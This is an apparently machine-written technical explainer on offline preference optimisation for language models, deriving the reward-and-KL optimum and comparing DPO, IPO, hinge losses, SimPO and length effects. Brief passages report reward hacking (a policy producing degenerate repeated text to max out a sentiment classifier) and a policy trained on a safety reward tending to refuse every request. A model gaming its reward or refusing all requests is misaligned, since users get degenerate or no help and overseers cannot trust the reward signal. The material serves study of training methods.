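# Offline preference optimisation for language models: DPO, DRO and related objectives, and the trade between reward and KL divergence

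## The goal: more reward without moving far from the starting model

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for improving a language model with a fixed set of responses that people, or other models, have already judged. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and the product of these token probabilities is the probability of a whole continuation. For a given prompt x, the model is therefore a probability distribution over responses y, written π(y|x) and called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Training should make good responses more probable and bad ones less probable, without damaging what the model could already do.

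### The data and the starting model

The most common kind of judgement is a comparison. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected several summaries of each of a set of Reddit posts and hired labellers to pick the better of two. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first date, at the beach. A model trained only on example summaries reduced the post to a question about what to bring and do, while a model trained on feedback also mentioned cycling and his nerves. Each labeller's choice is recorded as a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The team released 64,832 of these records.

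Scored data attach a number to a single response. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, take a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down as the standard case. Such ratings accumulate in user logs at little cost, whereas comparisons usually need paid raters, whose job gets harder as models improve and both answers in a pair are good. But when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they found that good labellers used the scale differently and that scores drifted as the model's output changed. They settled on asking labellers for the best of four responses. A reward model, a second network that maps a prompt and a response to a number, can also do the scoring, and it can score any number of responses to the same prompt.

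Preference training rarely starts directly from a pretrained model, because such a model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced George W. Bush's name, then a jumble of text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, answered in two sentences. That further training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which takes prompts with example answers and raises the probability of each answer, token by token, by minimising −log π(y|x). The resulting model answers in the right form, and a frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, which is the policy's starting point.

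Stiennon and colleagues point out that the SFT loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as less exact synonyms, and that it trains the model to put probability on poor demonstrations as well as good ones. It also gives the model no examples of answers to avoid, whereas comparisons do, and they judge the response as a whole. In the Reddit experiments, people preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between feedback training and supervised training.

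Those policies learned online, meaning that they generated new responses throughout training and a reward model scored them. Offline training uses only existing responses, which avoids this sampling. Each of Ziegler and colleagues' main runs used two million sampled continuations, and when they also collected human labels during the run, a bug in any one component could break the whole process. An offline method needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to stored text, and it can reuse a public dataset. But Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that existing offline methods reach the best policy only if the data cover the whole space of prompts and responses, which grows exponentially with length.

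### The objective and its penalty

Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Most of these methods aim, directly or approximately, at the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are improbable under the reference model. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The positive coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence.

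One reason to penalise movement away from the starting model is that the reward is nearly always a stand-in for what people want. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books, using a sentiment classifier as the reward and no penalty. For every passage they show, the model produced the same string, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the average score corresponded to 99.97% positive. The classifier had learned from product reviews, and its scores meant little on text so far from ordinary prose. Stiennon and colleagues say that one of the two purposes of their KL term is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

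KL penalties are also meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Its answers then lose their variety, and its probabilities can no longer be used to measure its uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues note a milder case, in which a policy that maximises a "safety reward" tends to refuse every request.

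The penalty keeps the model's language close to the reference model's, but it does not correct a bad reward. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once reversed the reward while leaving the pull towards natural text in place. Overnight, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit continuations, which the labellers had been told to rate lowest.

### Deriving the optimum

The objective has an exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues already used it in 2019, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation in full. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into a single sum over all responses:

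Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

Σ π(y) · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the bracket is the logarithm of one ratio, with π(y) on top and π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) underneath. The whole expression now looks like a KL divergence between the policy and a reweighted reference model. It is not quite one, because the reweighted values do not sum to one. Their sum is the normalising constant,

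Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With π\* in the denominator of the ratio, the quantity to minimise becomes

KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z

Z depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so only the first term affects which policy is best. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so π\* is the unique optimum. Multiplying back by −β shows that the best attainable score is β log Z, which is the value of the prompt. Any other policy scores β · KL(π ‖ π\*) lower.

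Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. Under this interpretation, the penalty turns reward maximisation into an update of an existing distribution.

A second derivation is worth knowing for the equation it produces. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on tailoring answers to individual users, handles the requirement that probabilities sum to one with a Lagrange multiplier. At the optimum, reward minus β times the log-ratio has to be the same for every response. If it were not, moving a little probability from a response with a lower figure to one with a higher figure would improve the objective. The common figure is the value of the prompt:

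r(y) − β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = β log Z

### Three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79, and dividing that column by Z gives the last one. Expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 with a KL of 0.32 nats, so the net score is 1.03, which equals log Z as expected. A policy that always gave answer C would earn a reward of 2, but its KL would be log 5, or 1.61 nats, so its net score would be 0.39, lower than the starting model's 0.70.

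Answer B's probability falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29, even though its reward of 1 is above the original average. An answer's probability rises only if its reward exceeds the value of the prompt, which is 1.03 here.

Lowering β raises both the expected reward of the optimal policy and its KL divergence from the reference model. At β = 2 the reward is 1.03 and the KL is 0.08 nats; at β = 0.5 they are 1.76 and 0.92. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that these policies also achieve the most reward possible under a fixed limit on KL. Varying β therefore traces the reward–KL frontier, which is the highest reward available at each distance from the reference model. The paper also proves that the optimal policy's gain in reward over the reference model equals β times the sum of the KL divergences between the two, taken in each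 direction. In the example with β = 1, the divergences are 0.323 and 0.327, and the gain is 0.65.

### Why nobody can compute the constant for text

Computing Z for three possible answers takes one line of arithmetic. Ziegler and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote continuations of 24 tokens, so a single prompt has more than 10^112 possible continuations. The sum for Z has a term for each one, and every term needs a reward.

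Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so one can estimate it by sampling responses and scoring them. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward this way on their sentiment task, but the method was impractical at larger KL divergences because the exponential lets rare, high-reward responses dominate the average. Suppose that at β = 1 one response in a million has a reward 20 points above all the others. That response contributes nearly 500 times as much to Z as all the others combined, but a sample of a thousand responses will almost certainly miss it.

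Z is even harder to compute from offline data, because the dataset typically holds only one or two judged responses to each prompt. Zhang (2026) notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that computing Z requires the reward of every outcome, or at least of several outcomes for the same prompt. Even if Z were known, the formula for π\* would only give the probability of each response, and training would still have to find network weights that come close to those probabilities. Offline objectives differ mainly in how they fit the weights without knowing Z.

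### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison contains no reward, only a choice, and people choose inconsistently. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed on the best response about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ at

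P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88, so a labeller would pick C over B, whose rewards differ by 1, about three times out of four. Fitting a reward model means adjusting r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is done by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. This makes the strong assumption that a single number per response can account for every choice.

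The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C would not change any preference, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of reward for a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this does not affect the optimal policy, because the addition multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z by exp(10/β), and the two factors cancel.

With a single rating, the prompt's value does not cancel out. Answer B's reward of 1 means it should become slightly less likely when the prompt's value is 1.03, but the same reward on a harder prompt with a value of 0.3 means the answer should become more likely. An objective for single ratings therefore needs a substitute for the value. According to Richemond and colleagues, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation assumes one constant for all the prompts in a batch, while their own direct reward optimisation trains a separate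 function to predict each prompt's value. When two answers to the same prompt both have scores, subtracting one score from the other cancels the value again and also shows how much better one answer is. Zhang places *REBEL* (2024), which regresses on differences in reward, among the methods that use such data. Some objectives for pairs drop the reference model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that one of these uses an odds-ratio score, which is not derived from the reward-and-KL objective in the way the log-ratio is.

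| Data for each prompt | Objectives | What happens to the normalising constant |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred and a rejected answer, with a reference model | DPO (direct preference optimisation), IPO (identity preference optimisation), SLiC (a hinge loss) | It cancels in the difference between the two answers |
| A preferred and a rejected answer, without a reference model | SimPO (simple preference optimisation), ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | It does not appear, since the loss uses only the policy's own probabilities |
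| One rated answer | KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), DRO (direct reward optimisation) | KTO assumes one constant per batch; DRO learns a value for each prompt |
| Several scored answers | REBEL, CoPG (contrastive policy gradient), QRPO (quantile reward policy optimisation) | It cancels between two scored answers, or follows from the scores of several |

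## Training on pairs with a reference model: DPO, IPO and hinge losses

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It relies on the normalising constant cancelling between two answers to the same prompt. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) and the hinge losses also use a judged pair, the policy and a frozen reference model, but they compute the loss differently.

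### Deriving DPO

At the optimum of the reward-and-KL objective, reward minus β times the log-ratio equals the value of the prompt. Moving the log-ratio to the other side expresses the reward through the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The equation can also be solved for the reward that makes a given policy optimal. For any policy that gives every response some probability, this reward is β times the policy's log-ratio to the reference model, up to a constant for each prompt. It is called the policy's implicit reward.

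Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model needs only r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log( π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The expression inside σ is β times the margin. In the example with three answers and β = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios for C and B are 0.97 and −0.03. They differ by 1, as do the two answers' rewards.

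The last step replaces the unknown π\* with the policy in training and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β · margin )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward in this way does not restrict which rewards the policy can represent. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function changes no preference and leaves exactly β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model. They also give a version for rankings of more than two answers.

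DPO therefore has the same solution as fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that a best-fitting reward function exists, which is not the case for some very ordinary data.

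### What each update does

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

∇L = −β · σ(−β · margin) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The weight σ(−β · margin) scales the step and equals the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is the better one. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair has a margin of zero, a loss of log 2 (about 0.693) and a weight of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.12 for a pair with a margin of +20 and 0.88 for one at −20, so the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly dominate the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

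β also sets how far the policy has to move to express a given preference. To predict a choice with 73% confidence, β times the margin has to be 1, which takes a margin of 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01.

"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. A positive margin means that the policy has moved towards the preferred answer, but the policy may still find the rejected one more probable. The metrics in training logs are also relative to the reference model. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the open-source TRL library, "rewards/accuracies" is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. "Rewards/margins" is the average of β times the margin, which usually grows because the rejected answer becomes less likely.

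### One form for several losses

Predicting which of two answers a labeller chose is a binary classification problem, and statisticians have devised many losses for such problems. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, used this to put the main pairwise objectives into one form:

L = f( β · margin )

Each objective corresponds to a choice of f. In the table, z stands for β times the margin.

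| Objective | f(z) | What happens as z grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−z)), the logistic loss | It falls towards zero but never reaches it |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z), the hinge loss | It reaches zero at z = 1 and stays there |
| IPO | (z − 1)², the squared loss | It reaches zero at z = 1 and then rises |

All three losses approximate the number of misclassified pairs, which has no useful gradient. Tang and colleagues require f to have a negative slope at zero, so that the first update widens the margin. They extend the DPO argument to the whole family, showing that the policy that minimises L is the optimal KL-regularised policy for whichever reward function minimises the same f on reward differences. Choosing f therefore means choosing how to fit rewards to comparisons. Three other losses from the classification literature (exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage) give objectives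 that nobody had yet used for preference training.

The hinge entry simplifies the original method. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) to human comparisons with the loss

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_target|x)

The first term falls to zero once the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ. The second is a supervised loss on a target answer, and it keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model without a second copy of the weights in memory. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) later added the reference model to the hinge loss by replacing the log-probabilities with log-ratios. Tang and colleagues' table uses this form without the supervised term, and TRL's "hinge" option also uses log-ratios.

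Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit post summaries, which came from other models. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model ranked the resulting summaries above human-written ones 83% of the time. The rate was 45% for the supervised model and only 52% after further supervised training on the preferred summaries alone, so most of the gain depended on using the rejected summaries too. The average summary also grew from 24 words to 41. Length kept rising during training, and the team used the ranking model to pick a checkpoint.

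Another version sampled eight summaries per post from the supervised model before training and used the ranking model to choose the pairs. It converged reliably and scored 86%, but the same ranking model was used for scoring. Human raters preferred a system of this kind to Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter reinforcement learning model in 66% of comparisons. Its summaries were slightly longer, however, and at the same length the two systems performed about equally well.

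### When one answer always wins

Suppose every labeller prefers y_w to y_l. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 5 makes that choice 99.3% likely and a gap of 10 makes it 99.995% likely, but only an infinite gap makes it certain. No finite reward fits best, so the condition for DPO's equivalence fails. In the optimal policy, the odds of y_w against y_l equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), so an infinite gap gives y_l zero probability however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

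The DPO loss, −log σ(β · margin), keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no minimum. A larger β makes the gradient fade at a smaller margin. The weight on a pair drops to 0.01 at a margin of 46 nats with β = 0.1, and at 4.6 nats with β = 1. But the gradient never reaches zero or changes sign, so β affects how quickly the policy drifts and does not set a point where it stops.

Small samples of labels are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with a single label is always unanimous. One dissenting label makes the solution finite. With four votes out of five for y_w, the DPO loss is lowest when β times the margin equals log 4, so the margin is 13.9 nats at β = 0.1.

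Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on three possible answers, a, b and c, with no prompt and a uniform reference model. Their dataset had three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO produced a policy that always chose a, at every β they tried. With real data, they worry more about the opposite case, in which an answer that never wins a comparison ends up with zero probability. When the space of answers is huge, many answers appear only once and lose.

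Training a separate reward model has the same problem in principle, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits: its training is regularised and its outputs stay finite, which keeps the final policy closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Results in *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) give this argument some support. Its method trains the policy to reproduce the reward differences given by an explicit reward model, and it performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

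The argument assumes that DPO training continues indefinitely, but a language model's training normally stops long before that. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a remedy, and they tested only problems with three or four answers. Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that losses like DPO's behave reasonably well when preferences aren't deterministic. But with only one label per pair, the training data cannot show the disagreement that would limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

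### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective. Let μ be the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. The policy should maximise

E[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to setting Ψ to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Log-odds have no upper limit, and they reward tiny gains near certainty as much as large ones elsewhere: moving from 50% to 73% adds 1, and so does moving from 99% to 99.6%.

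IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, the identity function, which gives the method its name. An answer's reward is now its chance of beating an answer drawn from μ. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so two rewards can differ by at most 1 and the optimal policy's margin cannot exceed 1/β.

To turn this into a loss, IPO uses each comparison twice. With the winner listed first, the label is 1 and the target for the margin is 1/β. With the loser first, the label is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant,

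L_IPO = ( margin − 1/(2β) )²

The target is halfway between the two. A single label is a poor estimate of how often each answer would beat other answers drawn from μ, but the errors cancel on average if the two answers in a pair are independent draws from μ. The method needs neither a reward model nor the Bradley–Terry assumption.

With two answers, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. Under DPO, the winner's probability tends to 1 for every β. For the three-answer dataset above, minimising the IPO loss at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 to a, b and c.

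The second result also shows a limitation of IPO, which applies the same target margin to every labelled pair, whether the better answer fixes a comma or avoids a dangerous mistake. Here the target is 0.5 for all three pairs, but margins add up, so if a leads b by 0.5 and b leads c by 0.5, a must lead c by 1. The solution is a compromise in which a leads b by 0.33, b leads c by 0.33 and a leads c by 0.67. Once a margin passes the target, the squared loss pushes it back down, even though the pair is ranked correctly.

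IPO can also reach zero loss while the policy still favours the rejected answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer exceeds that for the preferred one by more than the target. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, so if the reference model favours the rejected answer by 8 nats, a policy with zero loss still favours it by 3. Differences in length alone can easily produce gaps this large. If each token lowers the log-probability by half a nat on average, 20 extra tokens lower it by 10 nats.

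IPO's finite target limits only the difference between two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither DPO nor IPO keeps each answer's own probability close to the reference model's. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 give the same loss as −10 and −15, because both pairs differ by 5. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution only when the data and the reference model cover the same answers. If the reference model can produce a third answer that never appears in the data, infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

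### One pair under three losses

Suppose β = 0.1 and a pair's preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, while its rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The preferred answer is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about one twentieth as likely. The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5, so β times the margin is 0.5.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a pair has a margin of 5, meaning that the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one is 5 higher under the policy than under the reference model. The DPO loss is then −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, and its gradient has a weight of 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start of training. The hinge loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its gradient stays at full strength until the margin reaches 10. IPO's target margin is 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5, so its loss is zero and the pair no longer contributes to training.

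The next table shows how strongly each loss widens the margin at other points, measured as the fall in the loss for each extra nat of margin. For IPO, the table uses (β · margin − 1/2)², which has the same minimum as the loss above and is closer in scale to the other two losses.

| Margin | DPO | Hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0 |
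| 15 | 0.018 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0 | −0.900 |

Negative numbers mean that the loss narrows the margin. DPO's push at 50 nats is tiny but still positive.

These figures depend on IPO's target margin, which papers define differently. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues set it at 1/(2β). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses (β · margin − 1/2)², which gives the same target. Tang and colleagues and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) use (β · margin − 1)², which gives a target of 1/β. Under that version, the pair above has a target of 10, so IPO continues to widen its margin. Reproducing a run that used 1/(2β) in code that uses 1/β requires doubling β.

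According to an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library also handled log-probabilities differently, averaging them over the tokens of a response for IPO but summing them for DPO. For two 100-token answers, a target margin of 5 nats per token is 500 nats in total, so the same β sets a target 100 times as large with averaging as with summing. Anyone copying a value of β needs to check the formula and whether the code sums or averages. The scale of the loss also matters when training clips gradients or adds a second loss. At β = 0.1, the IPO loss written as (margin − 1/(2β))² is 100 times as large as when it is written as (β · margin − 1/2)².

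### How much the choice of f matters

Near the start of training, the smooth losses are more alike than their formulas suggest. When margins are small, Tang and colleagues approximate the average loss by

f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[margin] + ½ f″(0) · β² · E[margin²]

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the second term widens margins, while the third penalises large ones. The ratio of f″(0) to the size of f′(0) measures the strength of this penalty relative to the widening effect. It is ½ for DPO's logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same relative penalty while margins are small. The losses differ more at large margins, where the squared loss starts to shrink margins but the logistic loss still widens them.

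The third term restrains the policy differently from a KL penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of half the squared log-ratio, averaged over samples from the current policy. The offline losses average over stored answers instead, so they do not measure a shift towards answers outside the dataset. In a summarisation experiment with the squared loss, the two penalties rose and fell together when β was large and the policy stayed near the reference model, although KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the offline penalty from about 0.03 to 3. This relationship did not hold at small β.

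To find out whether any f gives a better trade-off, the team trained policies with all six losses over a range of β values and two learning rates, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, peaking at a similar height and a similar distance from the reference model. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly about 10 for the others. A separate comparison, in which the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, also found the losses roughly equal, with the best results at β between 0.1 and 1. On this task, tuning β therefore mattered more than choosing f, and comparing DPO with IPO at one shared β would mostly have measured the difference in how closely they keep the policy to the reference model.

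### Replacing the KL divergence

All of these losses assume a KL penalty, but the derivation also works for some other measures of distance. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) considers f-divergences, which average a convex function g of the ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the reference model's responses. (The paper calls this function f; g avoids confusion with the loss.) The implicit reward changes from β log u to β g′(u), and any constant shared by both answers still cancels. The usual KL has g′(u) = log u + 1, which gives DPO again. Forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, has g′(u) = −1/u, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence has g′(u) = log(2u/(1 + u)). For the pair above, the difference in implicit reward is 0.5 under DPO, 2.0 under forward KL and 0.29 under Jensen–Shannon. The implicit reward also stays below 0 under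 forward KL and below β log 2 under Jensen–Shannon, so large gaps have to come from making the rejected answer less likely. The method requires g′ to be invertible and undefined at u = 0, which rules out optimal policies that give an answer exactly zero probability. Total variation and chi-squared divergence don't meet this requirement. In the paper's experiments, the usual KL gave the best alignment scores but the least varied responses.

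## Training on pairs without a reference model: SimPO, ORPO and length

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) drop the reference model that DPO and IPO use, and compute the loss from the policy's probabilities alone. In DPO and IPO, the reference model cancels much of the effect of an answer's length, so SimPO and ORPO need another way to deal with length.

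### How length enters a log-probability

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be positive, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. Suppose two answers, one of 50 tokens and one of 200, both average −0.5 nats per token under a reference model, so their totals are −25 and −100 nats. If training then raises every token's log-probability by 0.05 nats, the shorter answer's total rises by 2.5 nats and the longer one's by 10.

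| | 50-token answer | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −25 | −100 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −22.5 | −90 |
| Log-ratio | 2.5 | 10 |
| Policy's log-probability per token | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Log-ratio per token | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The longer answer's log-probability under the reference model is 75 nats lower, although its tokens are no harder to predict. If labellers preferred the longer answer, training on summed log-probabilities would have to close that gap before the pair counted as correctly ranked. DPO avoids this because both answers' log-ratios between the policy and the reference model start at zero. But the same change per token still moves the longer answer's log-ratio four times as far, so long answers contribute most of the margin.

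Dividing by length makes the two answers count equally. It also makes the loss push a token in the 50-token answer four times as hard as one in the 200-token answer, whereas a summed loss pushes every token in the pair equally hard.

### Longer answers after DPO

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries. The preferred answers in these datasets are only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries). After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and lower values of β made them even longer.

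The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers sampled from the trained policy. Because this bias appears on text outside the dataset, accuracy on held-out pairs can look good while the policy drifts towards long answers.

Their remedy subtracts α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens and α is a small constant. Repeating the DPO derivation with this reward gives

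L = −log σ( β · margin + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

When the preferred answer is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. With α = 0.01, the weight on the first update falls from 0.5 to 0.18 if the preferred answer is 150 tokens longer, and rises to 0.82 if it is 150 tokens shorter.

On the dialogues, with β = 0.1, plain DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, while length and KL kept rising. The regularised run improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, less than 40% of the KL and almost half the length. Across runs, length and KL were only weakly related, so short answers do not show that a policy has stayed near the reference model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024)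 gives a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and its modified loss shortens answers by 10–40%.

DPO does not always lengthen answers. When Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct in *SimPO*, using pairs sampled from that model, average answer length on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fell from 1,899 to 1,837.

### SimPO

Meng and colleagues use the average log-probability as the reward, multiplied by β, and require the preferred answer to lead by a target margin γ:

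L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

The SimPO paper recommends a β between 2 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. This β scales the reward but does not come from a KL term, so its values are not comparable with DPO's. The loss keeps widening the gap between the two responses' rewards after it reaches γ, whereas IPO's loss stops widening the gap at its target. The weight on the pair is 0.5 when the gap equals γ and shrinks as the gap grows.

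With β = 2 and γ = 1, that halfway point is a gap of 0.5 nats per token. For two 200-token answers, the total gap is 100 nats, the margin that gives 73% confidence in DPO at β = 0.01. SimPO measures the gap from zero rather than from the starting model, so some pairs have part of it before training begins.

The main argument for using average log-probability as the reward is that it resembles the quantity that guides generation. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO policy's implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability. Under SimPO, the reward and the average log-probability give the same ranking by construction. The resemblance to generation is loose, however, because beam search commonly ranks candidates by average log-probability, while ordinary sampling draws an answer according to the probability of the whole sequence.

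The evidence for dividing by length is stronger. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, a Mistral 7B model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. It also learned the wrong ranking for pairs whose preferred answer was shorter. The rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. CPO, a related loss that sums log-probabilities and uses no reference model, produced answers 50% longer on average than SimPO's.

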